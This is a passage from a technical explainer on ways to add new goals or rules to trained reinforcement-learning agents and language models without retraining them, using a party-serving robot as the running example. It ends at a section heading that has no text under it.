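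The experiments also included simpler ways to combine the old policy with the new reward. A "greedy" version, which estimated the future extra reward separately from the base task, did much worse at parking. Another version added to the reward a penalty for departing from the base policy, but its learning algorithm failed to find a policy that could park well.

### Planning instead of learning

Residual Q-learning can also be written as an ordinary maximum-entropy problem. Adding log π(a|s) to both sides of the final equation for D gives the equation for an agent whose reward is

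x(s, a) + log π(a|s)

or, in the general version, x + wα log π. The log-probability stands in for the missing base reward. An algorithm that can plan for this reward can change the robot's behaviour without learning D in advance.

Li and colleagues did this on the highway with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The car kept to the right about as well as it did with the learned D, scoring 0.96 on the lane measure. But the search used the simulator's own rules to make its predictions, so they were better than a real car's would be. Tree search also requires a limited set of actions to choose from.

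Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, extended the approach to continuous actions such as steering angles. The name comes from *model predictive path integral* control, an existing planning method. At each decision, the planner does the following:

1. It runs the base policy forward in a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. This gives a provisional sequence of actions.
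2. It creates many variants of the sequence by adding random noise, and uses the model to predict where each one leads.
3. It scores each variant by adding up the discounted extra reward and weighted log-probability of every step, with a correction for the noise.
4. It averages the variants, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher scores.
5. The agent carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state.

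Planning with a dynamics model doesn't require training a policy or a value function, but the model itself usually has to be learned. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on data from the base policy, with noise added to its actions, because a model trained only on the policy's usual behaviour may predict poorly once the planner departs from it. In the "few-shot" version, they also updated the model with data from the planner's behaviour.

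The first tests of the method used four simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the extra reward penalised bending one joint, as an owner might want if that joint's motor were damaged. The method raised the total of base and extra reward from 1,001 to 1,936. Residual Q-learning reached 2,185 after 4 million steps of training but only −265 after 200,000. The paper gives conflicting figures for how much data the dynamics model needed, 2,000 steps in one place and 200,000 in another, so it is unclear exactly how much less data the method used than residual Q-learning.

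The log-probabilities made little difference on three of the four bodies, where a planner that started from the base policy's actions but scored only the extra reward did just as well. The exception was the ant, a four-legged body with a base reward for running in one direction and an extra reward for moving at right angles to it. Its total reward was 6,847 with the log-probabilities and 6,104 without them, which was less than the 6,334 that the unmodified base policy earned.

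A more demanding test used GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players of the game Gran Turismo Sport. It often cut across the grass, which would be risky in a real car, so the researchers added a goal of staying on the track. They had access to its policy network but not its value function. The table shows averages over 30 laps.

| Method | Lap time in seconds | Steps off the track |
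|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy, unmodified | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI with updated model | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Residual Q-learning, 80,000 laps of training | 130.0 | 0.9 |
| Residual Q-learning, 2,000 laps of training | Did not finish a lap | Did not finish a lap |
| Planning for the extra reward alone | Did not finish a lap | Did not finish a lap |

The updated planner reduced the steps off the track by 95% and made the lap about 4% slower. Its dynamics model used about 2,000 laps of data, plus 100 for the update. This result is the best evidence that log-probabilities can preserve a complex skill, because a car can obey a rule about staying on the track by standing still, and only the log-probabilities rewarded racing.

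The planner still left the track occasionally, though only slightly, and all the tests were in simulators. The planner also looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The log-probabilities partly make up for this on the base task, because they reflect long-term base value, but nothing does the same for the extra goal. For example, a party robot that planned two seconds ahead would get no guidance from a reward that arrives only after it has served the last guest.

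A monitored rule makes the dynamics model harder to build. The planner must calculate the extra reward for future events, so its model must also predict the fluents. For the ban on alcohol, these include the guests' ages.

### Training a copy of the policy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, brought the idea to policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. The base policy stays frozen and supplies log-probabilities, while a copy of it learns from the reward

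x(s, a) + w′ log π(a|s) − β log π_copy(a|s)

Here w′ is the product wα, and the last term rewards the copy for keeping its choices random. If w′ and β are equal, the last two terms form a *KL penalty*, which engineers often use to keep a policy from changing too much during further training. Wang and colleagues show that with this penalty, the copy learns to maximise the sum of the base and extra rewards if the base policy is an optimal maximum-entropy policy with the same temperature.

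Real policies rarely meet these conditions, so Wang and colleagues recommend tuning w′ and β separately. In their ant experiment, the KL version used 0.0001 for both. The ant moved in the new direction but kept 369 of the 4,581 points of base reward that the original policy earned. With w′ raised to 0.01, it kept 1,341, and its total reward was 5,568, above the original policy's 4,875. A policy trained on both rewards earned 3,543 points of base reward and 6,185 in total.

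On the half-cheetah, the method scored within about 1% of a policy trained on both rewards. On the hopper, a one-legged body that was supposed to jump higher, it reduced the total reward from the unchanged policy's 5,134 to 4,401. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a base policy that departs too far from the theory's assumptions.

This method requires a good deal of retraining, with 5 million steps for each copy. Making a copy also requires access to the base policy's parameters, while the other methods based on log-probabilities can work with the policy's outputs.

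### Learning the extra reward from interventions

All these methods need somebody to write the extra reward. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead infers it from a person who watches the robot and takes over when it does something they dislike.

The designers choose *features* that might matter to the person, such as a car's speed or lane. The extra reward is a weighted sum of these features, and all weights start at zero. The software compares the features during the person's interventions with those in simulated runs of the current policy. If the person drives in the right-hand lane more often than the policy does, the weight for that lane goes up. Residual Q-learning then updates the policy, and the cycle repeats until the person intervenes less than a set share of the time.

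In one experiment, people kept a simulated car in the right lane. In another, they made a real robot arm push a wine bottle near its base so that it wouldn't tip over. To reduce interventions to 5% of the time, MEReQ needed an average of 654 steps of human control on the highway and 423 with the bottle. A method that also started from the base policy, but inferred the person's entire reward instead of only the extra part, needed 1,270 and 564. Each method had only three trials, so the evidence is modest, particularly for the bottle.

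The features limit what the method can learn. In the bottle experiment, they included the height of the robot's tool above the table, which was exactly what the person cared about. At the party, the robot could not learn a rule about age from any number of interventions unless the features included age or something closely related to it.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses an even simpler signal, a reward of −1 each time the supervisor presses an emergency stop. Its method, RIFT, feeds this reward into residual Q-learning and needs no hand-chosen features. The paper tests RIFT on a simulated spacecraft that has to land, with a supervisor that stops any descent that is too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, whereas RIFT learned to land because the base policy's probabilities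 still favoured landing. The supervisors in these experiments were programs, so it is not yet known how well RIFT works with human supervisors.

### Adding a correction to each action

An older approach doesn't use probabilities at all. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, add a learned correction f(s) to the action that the base policy chooses:

new action = π(s) + f(s)

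This works when actions are numbers, such as the distance to move a gripper. The base policy can be any program that outputs an action, including a deterministic one. The correction starts at zero, as in *Residual Compliant Policy*. Silver and colleagues also train the value function alone before changing any actions, because a poor value function could make a good policy worse.

In one task, a robot had to push a block to a target, but the block was more slippery than the robot's controller was designed for, so the robot pushed it off the table. After 1 million simulator steps, a learned correction to the controller's actions fixed the problem. An agent that learned from scratch for the same number of steps didn't touch the block. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) applies a similar correction to policies that imitate demonstrations, and draws half of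 each training batch from those demonstrations.

To add a new rule this way, an owner would have to know the base reward or write a substitute for it. Silver and colleagues trained the correction on the reward for the whole task. If the party robot's correction learned only from a penalty for serving beer to minors, its training would not reward it for preserving the deliveries, and it could satisfy the rule by preventing the robot from reaching anyone.

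### How much training each method needs

These methods leave the original policy's parameters unchanged, but most train something else. The amounts in the table come from different tasks, so they indicate only the rough scale.

| Method | What needs training | Amount in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Residual Q-learning | The residual value function and, for continuous actions, a new policy | 4 million steps in MuJoCo, 80,000 laps in Gran Turismo |
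| Tree search | Nothing, if an exact simulator is available | None |
| Residual-MPPI | The dynamics model | About 2,000 laps, plus 100 for the update |
| Residual Policy Gradient | A copy of the base policy and a new value function | 5 million steps |
| MEReQ | The weights of the extra reward and a residual policy | 20,000 to 40,000 simulator steps, plus several hundred steps of human control |
| Residual policy learning | The correction and a value function | 1 million steps for the slippery block |

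Only the planning methods can adopt a new goal without further training, and only if they already have a suitable dynamics model. With residual Q-learning, a new rule normally requires a new D.

### When the probabilities are misleading

**Deterministic policies.** A deterministic policy gives one action a probability of 1 and the rest 0, so multiplying the probabilities changes nothing. Pronovost and colleagues therefore require a base policy that gives every action some chance. The owner could add randomness, for example by giving 1% to every action the robot would not have chosen, but the formula would then treat all those alternatives as equally good. If a penalty stopped the robot from taking beer to the child, the robot would be as likely to drop the glass as to serve the adult. If the supplier also provides the Q-values, the owner could turn them into approximate probabilities. Otherwise,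 an action mask or a learned correction is more suitable.

**Imitated policies.** A policy trained on demonstrations reflects how often people took each action, which is not always a good guide to the action's value. If human waiters never walked behind the bar, the robot's probability of doing so will be close to zero, whether that route is dangerous or merely unnecessary. The probabilities are even less reliable in situations missing from the demonstrations, and a new rule can easily lead the robot into them.

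In the parking task, Li and colleagues also started from a policy that imitated their trained driver, which parked successfully in only 71% of episodes. Adding the goal raised this to 84%, probably because the penalty for touching the lines also guided the car into the space. But the car avoided the lines in only 66% of episodes, compared with 96% when they started from the better policy. They suggest including obvious parts of the base task, such as avoiding collisions, in the extra reward. The result then depends less on the imitating policy, but the owner must write down part of the base reward.

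A base policy can also lack information the new goal requires. Pronovost and colleagues deliberately trained such a policy only to avoid emergency stops. It completed the task nearly half the time. RIFT barely improved on that because the policy's probabilities contained no information about the task beyond what the stops already provided.

Neural networks can be more confident than their values justify. If a network gives beer a probability of 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.8, the extra reward needed to make juice equally likely rises from 1.39 to 4.6. A reward of 3, which should be enough, would then leave beer more likely. If the network is equally overconfident in every state, the owner can compensate by lowering the weight wα, but no single weight can correct a policy that is overconfident in only some states.

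The base policies in the Residual Policy Gradient experiments had a related problem. Wang and colleagues gave each policy the same spread of actions in every state, because this made training more stable. For a policy with bell-shaped action probabilities and a fixed spread σ, the log-probability of an action falls by

(distance from the policy's preferred action)² / 2σ²

The penalty for a deviation is therefore the same everywhere. A party robot with such a policy would be penalized as much for moving its arm five centimetres off course in an empty room as beside a tray of full glasses, even though only the second mistake would greatly reduce its base reward.

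## Training an agent in advance to accept new goals

The action probabilities of a frozen policy are at best a rough guide to the value of its actions. A supplier who expects owners to add goals later can store those values in a form that owners can reweight, or train the robot on so many goals that it can take a new one as an input. The owner can then change the goal without further learning, but the supplier's choices during training limit which goals the owner can add.

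### Successor features

Suppose the party robot comes with two policies. Over an evening, the fast one makes 10 deliveries and 4 spills on average, and the careful one makes 7 deliveries and no spills. With a reward of 1 per delivery and no penalty for spills, the fast policy is better. If the owner adds a penalty p per spill, the fast policy is worth 10 − 4p and the careful one is still worth 7, so the careful policy is better once p exceeds 0.75. The owner can work this out without running the robot again, because the penalty doesn't change how often each policy spills.

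Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of calculation into a general method. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe what happened in that step:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ could be the number of deliveries and φ₂ the number of spills. The *successor feature* ψᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of feature i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The Q-value of that policy is

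Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. An agent can learn successor features with the same algorithms as Q-values, using each feature in place of the reward. The owner's penalty then only changes the weights from (1, 0) to (1, −p).

With *generalised policy improvement*, the robot can switch between policies during an evening. At each step, it calculates the Q-value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Suppose half of all evenings are crowded. The fast policy always makes 10 deliveries, but it spills 8 drinks when the room is crowded and none when it is quiet. With a penalty of 1 per spill, the fast policy earns 2 on a crowded evening and 10 on a quiet one, while the careful policy earns 7 on both. A robot that chooses by the current state is careful in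 a crowd and fast otherwise, so it earns 8.5 on average, compared with 6 for the fast policy and 7 for the careful one.

### What the guarantee covers

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state, if the stored Q-values are exact. If the Q-values are wrong by up to ε, the combined policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε / (1 − γ).

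A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new reward. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for its own weights and that only the weights change, not the environment or the features. The loss is then at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. An agent should therefore do well on a goal that resembles one it has trained for.

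For the party robot, this guarantee is weak. Suppose each step brings at most one delivery or one spill, so that φ_max is 1. With γ = 0.9 and exact values, the loss is at most 20 times the distance. If the nearest stored policy was trained with a spill penalty that differs by 1, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 20. But with a new penalty of 1, the robot's total always lies between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than 20 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the supplier needs a stored policy within 0.05 of the new penalty, so covering penalties from 0 to 5 takes about 50 policies.

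The combined policy can also miss a plan that no stored policy contains. For example, fetching lids for the glasses from the kitchen might prevent spills with little extra effort. But if neither policy ever uses lids, the stored values give the robot no reason to take the first step towards the kitchen.

### Goals outside the features

If the neighbours complain about noise, the owner can't penalise it by changing the weights, because the supplier's only features are deliveries and spills. Two policies with the same numbers of deliveries and spills always get the same value, even if one is much noisier. The owner could install a microphone and add noise as a third feature, but the robot would then have to learn how much noise to expect from each policy.

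*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees are possible even for rewards that the features can't express exactly. These guarantees are useful when the features come close to expressing the new goal, but they help little if the features measure spills and the new goal is about noise.

Rules that depend on history also need a monitor state. A supplier could build in the monitor state for the rule against second drinks, but the agent would still need further training to follow a later rule with a different automaton.

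### Tests of successor features

In the first test by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and could pick up three kinds of objects on the way. The reward for each kind was a random number between −1 and 1. These rewards changed every 20,000 steps to create a new task, for 250 tasks in all. The agent using successor features had an average return more than double that of another method for reusing old policies, which did about twice as well as ordinary Q-learning. The agent continued to learn during each task, so this is mainly evidence that successor features speed up learning.

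The second test is closer to the owner's situation. As a simulated arm with two joints trained to reach four of 12 targets, it also improved at reaching the other eight. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already provided for the eight that weren't used in training.

### Switching off part of a reward

In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) applied the same kind of weighting to an agent with a single policy. Their agent played Coup, a card game in which players can lie about their cards. The agent learned separate values for winning, lying, challenging other players and baiting them into mistaken challenges. During training, only the value for winning affected its choices.

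After training the agent, the researchers gave the value for lying a weight between −5 and 5 and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. With negative weights, the agent almost stopped lying and won nearly as often as before. With a weight of 1, it lied up to 70% of the time, and it won less often as the weight increased. Keane and colleagues suggest that an agent that avoids lies only has to change the few moves where it would have lied, whereas one that seeks lies takes growing risks.

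The agent had learned to predict only successful lies, because a lie that another player exposed counted as zero. A negative weight therefore penalises only successful lies. This does little harm in Coup, where a player caught lying already loses a card, but the same scheme elsewhere could leave failed deceptions unpunished. The values are also reliable only if the agent keeps playing as it did in training. The ordered restraining bolt has the same weakness when an owner suspends a norm. The method requires an agent that chooses actions by Q-values, and Keane and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend it to agents that learn a policy directly.

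### Giving the agent its goal as an input

Agents that take their goal as an input are called *goal-conditioned*. A common technique, hindsight experience replay, makes training them on many goals more efficient. If the robot sets out for table 3 but ends up at table 5, the episode is still an example of how to reach table 5, so the robot can learn from it as if table 5 had been the goal.

In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) trained such agents without any outside reward and tested them in three small environments. The agents chose their own goals from the situations they might observe. On a 48-cell grid with a cliff, they learned to reach all 38 reachable cells. On a slippery frozen lake, most versions matched an agent trained on the real reward but took two to three times as long.

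The third environment had a car in a valley between two hills. The agents sometimes reached the top of the harder hill but did not retain the ability. In both the lake and hill environments, success on individual goals rose and fell during training, even while the average over all goals was stable or improving. An owner who cares about one goal should therefore test that goal rather than rely on the average.

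This type of goal can also be narrow. For the car, each goal was a single observation, made up of a position and a speed, so the agent could not be given the goal "Be at the top of the hill, at any speed". Åström and colleagues are working on goals that cover a range. "Never give a minor a beer" is even harder to express as this type of goal, because it applies to a whole evening rather than describing a situation to reach.

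### Agents that follow instructions in temporal logic

An agent can also take a temporal-logic formula as its goal. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent the part of the formula it still has to fulfil. If the instruction is ◇(drink ∧ ◇snack), "serve a drink and then a snack", software shortens it to ◇snack once the agent has served the drink. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false.

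The remaining formula serves as the monitor state. A formula, unlike the integer that a restraining bolt sends, is built from operators and fluents that the agent has seen in thousands of other formulas, so the agent can respond sensibly to a new combination of them.

Vaezipoor and colleagues tested this on a 7-by-7 grid, with 12 letters as fluents. They drew the training instructions at random from more than 5 × 10³⁹ ordered tasks, or from more than 970 million tasks that also included letters to avoid, so most test instructions were new to the agent. They then tested instructions larger than any in training. The table shows the average reward for the version that trained on formulas alone before it saw the grid.

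| Type of instruction | Same size as in training | Longer sequences | More parts to fulfil in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered tasks | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Tasks with letters to avoid | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The test sequences were up to three times as long as those in training for the ordered tasks and twice as long for the others. The weak result, 0.64, means the agent failed or ran out of time in at least 18% of runs. It had trained on instructions with at most two parallel parts, and the test had up to three. A party rule with one part per guest also has parallel parts, so the supplier should train with at least as many guests as the owner is likely to invite.

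In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) train one basic skill per fluent and combine the skills' values with simple arithmetic. The agent takes the larger of two values for "A or B" and the smaller for "A and B". For "not A", it subtracts the value of A from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values. The rule's automaton determines which combination the agent needs at each stage.

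In a simulated office, the agent learned 11 skills in 100,000 steps. With no further training, it then performed four tasks near-optimally, including "deliver coffee and mail to the office without breaking any decoration". Ordinary Q-learning failed to learn the hardest task even with 400,000 steps. In a second environment, where the agent worked from images, it performed close to optimally on average, but small errors in the skills sometimes added up to failure on tasks with difficult constraints.

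Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the combined policy fulfils the rule, though not always by the shortest route. They assume that actions have predictable results and that, from any state, the agent can bring about every combination of the fluents in the rule. The second assumption doesn't hold at a party where the juice can run out.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses the automaton to list the ways to fulfill a formula, each of which is a sequence of things to reach and avoid. The agent has already trained on random sequences of this kind, and its value function estimates which of the listed sequences is most likely to succeed quickly. For "reach green or yellow, but never blue", the agent should choose yellow if blue zones surround the green one.

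Jackermeier and Abate trained each method for 15 million steps per environment and tested it on complex formulas without further training. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the formulas in each environment. GCRL-LTL, one of the methods they compared, learns skills for single fluents and searches the automaton for an order in which to use them.

| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
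|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with letters | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| Robot among coloured zones | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| Plane with overlapping regions | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

DeepLTL also handles instructions that never end, such as going back and forth between two zones. It has high success rates on unfamiliar instructions, but it fails in up to one run in seven, so it still needs an action mask to enforce strict rules.

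Researchers disagree about how far ahead such an agent should look. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms have a blue square, but only one has a red square and only the other has a green one. An agent told only to "go to blue", and not which color comes next, picks the wrong room half the time. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, nevertheless found that their agent, which pursues one subgoal at a time, did substantially better than earlier methods. It treats things to avoid as hard constraints, not as penalties to weigh against progress, and switches to another subgoal if the current one takes too long. Switching helps when a subgoal turns out to be impossible, but not when the agent is already locked in the wrong room. Their result is probably better evidence that simpler training and stricter safety constraints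 help than that planning ahead is unnecessary.

Newer work addresses cases where more than one fluent is true at once, as "minor" and "alcohol" can be. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) report in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that existing agents fall short in these cases. They instead give the policy short logical conditions taken from the automaton, and report better results in a chess-based environment. In a paper of the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) add a way for the policy to account for future subgoals.

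All these agents work with a fixed set of fluents, though Vaezipoor and colleagues report early experiments in which agents handled some new ones. LTL2Action also relies on error-free detectors.

### Preparing for any reward

*Zero-shot reinforcement learning* aims for an agent that can act well on any reward function without further training or planning. Its best-known method starts from the *successor measure*, which records the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit each future state. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and adding the results gives a Q-value. If the robot heads for the child from the bar, the state "the child has a beer" has a discounted weight of 0.81. If the owner changes the reward for that state from 1 to −4, the Q-value of heading for the child becomes −3.24, and the robot heads for the adult instead, which has a Q-value of 0.59.

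A full table of this kind is far too large for most environments. *Forward-backward representations* compress it into two learned functions, F and B, each of which outputs a short list of d numbers:

expected visits to s⁺ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)

For a new reward r, the agent computes the list z by adding up B(s⁺) × r(s⁺) over all states s⁺. It then acts on the Q-values F(s, a, z) · z, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The supplier trains the policy for many values of z beforehand, so the owner only has to supply the reward.

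Nobody has to choose the features, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts as an advantage over successor features. However, the agent cannot adapt to every reward. If d is 50, it behaves the same way for all rewards that produce the same 50 numbers, even if those rewards differ greatly. The reward must also be a function of the agent's state, so a rule about second drinks again requires the right monitor state from the start.

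*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which forward-backward representations outperformed successor features across a wider range of settings. It also notes that earlier methods do worse on small datasets with little variety. Training usually relies on recorded behaviour, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the agent can misjudge actions that the recordings don't cover. For example, a robot might misjudge how to take a beer back from a guest if no robot in the recordings ever did so.

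One remedy is to collect better data. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) trains several versions of F, treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and has the agent gather the data that should reduce that uncertainty most. The paper reports that this takes less data than other ways of exploring. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that the standard method may also miss the best policy when that policy is to choose at random with equal probabilities. For example, an owner who wants the robot to divide its time evenly between two rooms could run into this problem.

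### What the preparation buys

The amounts of training in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Preparation in the tests | What an owner can add later |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features | 20,000 steps for each task in the four rooms | New weights for the chosen features |
| Strategy Masking | One agent with a separate value for each part of the reward | New weights for those parts |
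| Goal-conditioned agent | Practice on goals the agent chose itself | A single situation to reach |
| Skill machines | 100,000 steps for 11 skills in the office | Rules about the known fluents |
| DeepLTL | 15 million steps per environment | Rules about the known fluents, including endless ones |
| Forward-backward representations | Data on how the environment responds, without rewards | Rewards that depend on the state, approximately |

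Agents that accept a wider range of goals retain less of their original task. With successor features and Strategy Masking, the agent keeps its base reward and the owner adds a term to it. An agent that follows formulas has no base reward, so the owner's formula has to include the deliveries as well as the ban on alcohol for minors. Otherwise, nothing directs the robot to deliver anything. With a forward-backward agent, the owner has to write out the base reward along with the new penalty, but the supplier may not have disclosed that reward.

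Training an agent in advance makes most sense for a supplier with many customers, because one long training run can cover hundreds of house rules. For a single rule that will never change, attaching a monitor and letting the robot practise probably takes less effort.

Training an agent in advance can't make up for a missing sensor. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an agent that can sense only blue cannot learn to find green regions placed at random. Similarly, the original party robot cannot sense age, so it cannot learn goals that depend on it.

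## Adding a reward to a language model as it generates text

An add-on can also apply an extra reward to a language model without changing the model's parameters. Suppose the party's host uses a chatbot to answer guests' questions and wants it to steer young guests towards soft drinks, a goal its developer never considered. The add-on can score several finished answers and keep the best one, or it can adjust the model's probabilities while the model writes. Both methods depend on the quality of the score, and optimizing harder for a flawed score eventually makes the answers worse.

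### The model as a policy

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Transfer Q Star* (2024) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt followed by all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with the chosen token added at the end, so the result of an action is never uncertain. The model is a policy because it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The extra reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers, and only when the answer is complete.

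The state contains the whole text, so a rule about the text rarely needs a separate memory. For example, if the chatbot has already recommended a drink, that recommendation is part of the state. The state doesn't include facts that nobody has typed, such as a guest's age, so these are hidden from the chatbot, as they were from the robot.

### Keeping the best of several answers

In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the add-on returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. If the chatbot recommends a soft drink in 20% of its answers and the reward model always scores those highest, best-of-16 recommends one 97% of the time. If the chatbot recommends one in 0.1% of its answers, best-of-16 raises the rate to 1.6%.

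Researchers measure how far an add-on moves a model with the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. The unit is the *nat*. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its abilities. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Many papers had treated this formula as the exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible answers, each with a probability of ½, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so rare that the n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat.

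The bound grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 nats with 1,000 samples, so large changes to the model's behaviour require very many samples. Beirami and colleagues also show that the answer selected from n samples outscores a single ordinary answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16.

### Adjusting the probability of each token

An owner who can read the token probabilities can change them as the model writes. *Controlled decoding*, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) described in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, uses the same kind of reweighting as residual Q-learning:

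new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × score)

Here λ sets the strength of the extra reward. Suppose a 15-year-old asks what to drink, the model has written "Try the", and only three tokens are possible. With λ = 1, the calculation is:

| Next token | Old probability | Score | Old probability × exp(score) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| shandy | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
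| juice | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.59 |

Juice goes from the least likely token to the most likely, but the chatbot still recommends alcohol about 41% of the time. With λ = 2 this falls to 7%, and a strict ban would again require a mask. At this one token choice, the model diverges from the original by 0.77 nats. Divergences add up over the tokens of an answer, so three equally strong interventions would exceed the limit for best-of-16.

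The difficulty is scoring an unfinished answer, because the rest of the answer can change its meaning. For example, "Try the juice" could continue with "if you are driving, otherwise have a beer". *GenARM* (2024) notes that one earlier method, ARGS, scores incomplete answers with a reward model designed for whole ones, which makes the scores inaccurate. Other methods write out a full answer for each candidate token, which is slow. *GenARM* instead trains a reward model that scores individual tokens.

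Mudgal and colleagues instead train a value model, called a *prefix scorer*, to predict the reward of the finished answer from its beginning. They tried two training methods. In the first, the base model finishes many answers, and each final reward is the target for every earlier point in that answer. The second resembles Q-learning and computes its targets from the scorer's own estimates for the possible next tokens, so it can learn from existing text.

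Both versions predict the reward the unmodified model would receive if it finished the answer. Residual Q-learning also accounts for how the add-on will influence the rest of the answer. A prefix scorer can therefore undervalue a beginning that leads to a good answer only if the add-on keeps guiding the model.

Controlled decoding can also work in blocks. The model writes K possible continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the add-on keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and the process repeats. When the reward was the length of the answer, blocks with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50. This is plausible because the bound on the divergence is 0.96 nats per block for K = 6, so it is 2.9 nats for three blocks, the same as for best-of-50. *REAR* (2026) also ranks whole or partial answers, so it can work with either best-of-n or a tree search.

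### Comparison with fine-tuning

An alternative is to fine-tune the model on the same reward. Mudgal and colleagues compared the two approaches on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, by measuring how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. For fine-tuning, they used PPO and two methods that learn from pairs of answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its variant IPO.

| Reward | Blockwise controlled decoding against fine-tuning | Against best-of-n |
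|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO | About equal, with far fewer samples |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Much better than PPO and IPO | Worse |
| Quality of summaries | Better than IPO, the only one tested | Worse |

Adjusting each token separately worked well for length but barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness. The value model may be part of the reason, since it picked the answer people preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from.

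At the same KL divergence, controlled decoding can take more computation than a fine-tuned model, which needs to write only one answer. When the researchers let the DPO model choose from as many samples as controlled decoding used, controlled decoding still increased length more. Controlled decoding also needed fewer samples when it was applied to the DPO model. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it did about as well with K = 8 on that model as with K = 32 on the original model. These results come from a small model that is now several years old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

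Fine-tuning takes extra computation once, whereas an add-on takes extra computation for every answer. Best-of-n generates n times as much text and can't show the user anything until all n answers are finished. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) attributes most of the inefficiency of such methods to calls to an external reward model, and replaces that model with a small language model that already reflects the preferences. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) keeps the reward model but uses a small language model to draft the candidates. This reduced waiting time by up to 28% on mathematics and science benchmarks.

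### Combining several rewards

An owner can combine two rewards by adding their scores. Suppose a second reward in the drinks example gives juice a score of −2 because the bar is running low. The total scores for beer, shandy and juice become 0, 1 and 1, and their probabilities become 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so the second reward undoes most of the first one's effect.

Controlled decoding can use a separate prefix scorer for each reward. The owner can then change the weights on the rewards at any time without more training, as with successor features. A model fine-tuned on one mixture of rewards would need new training for a different mixture.

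Mudgal and colleagues tried this with their score for helpfulness and harmlessness, which on its own also made answers longer. Adding a negative reward for length kept the answers at their original length, but they then won fewer comparisons against the base model, so some of the apparent improvement had come with the extra length. An owner can use the weights to choose a compromise between the two rewards, but the rewards still conflict.

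### When a higher score means a worse answer

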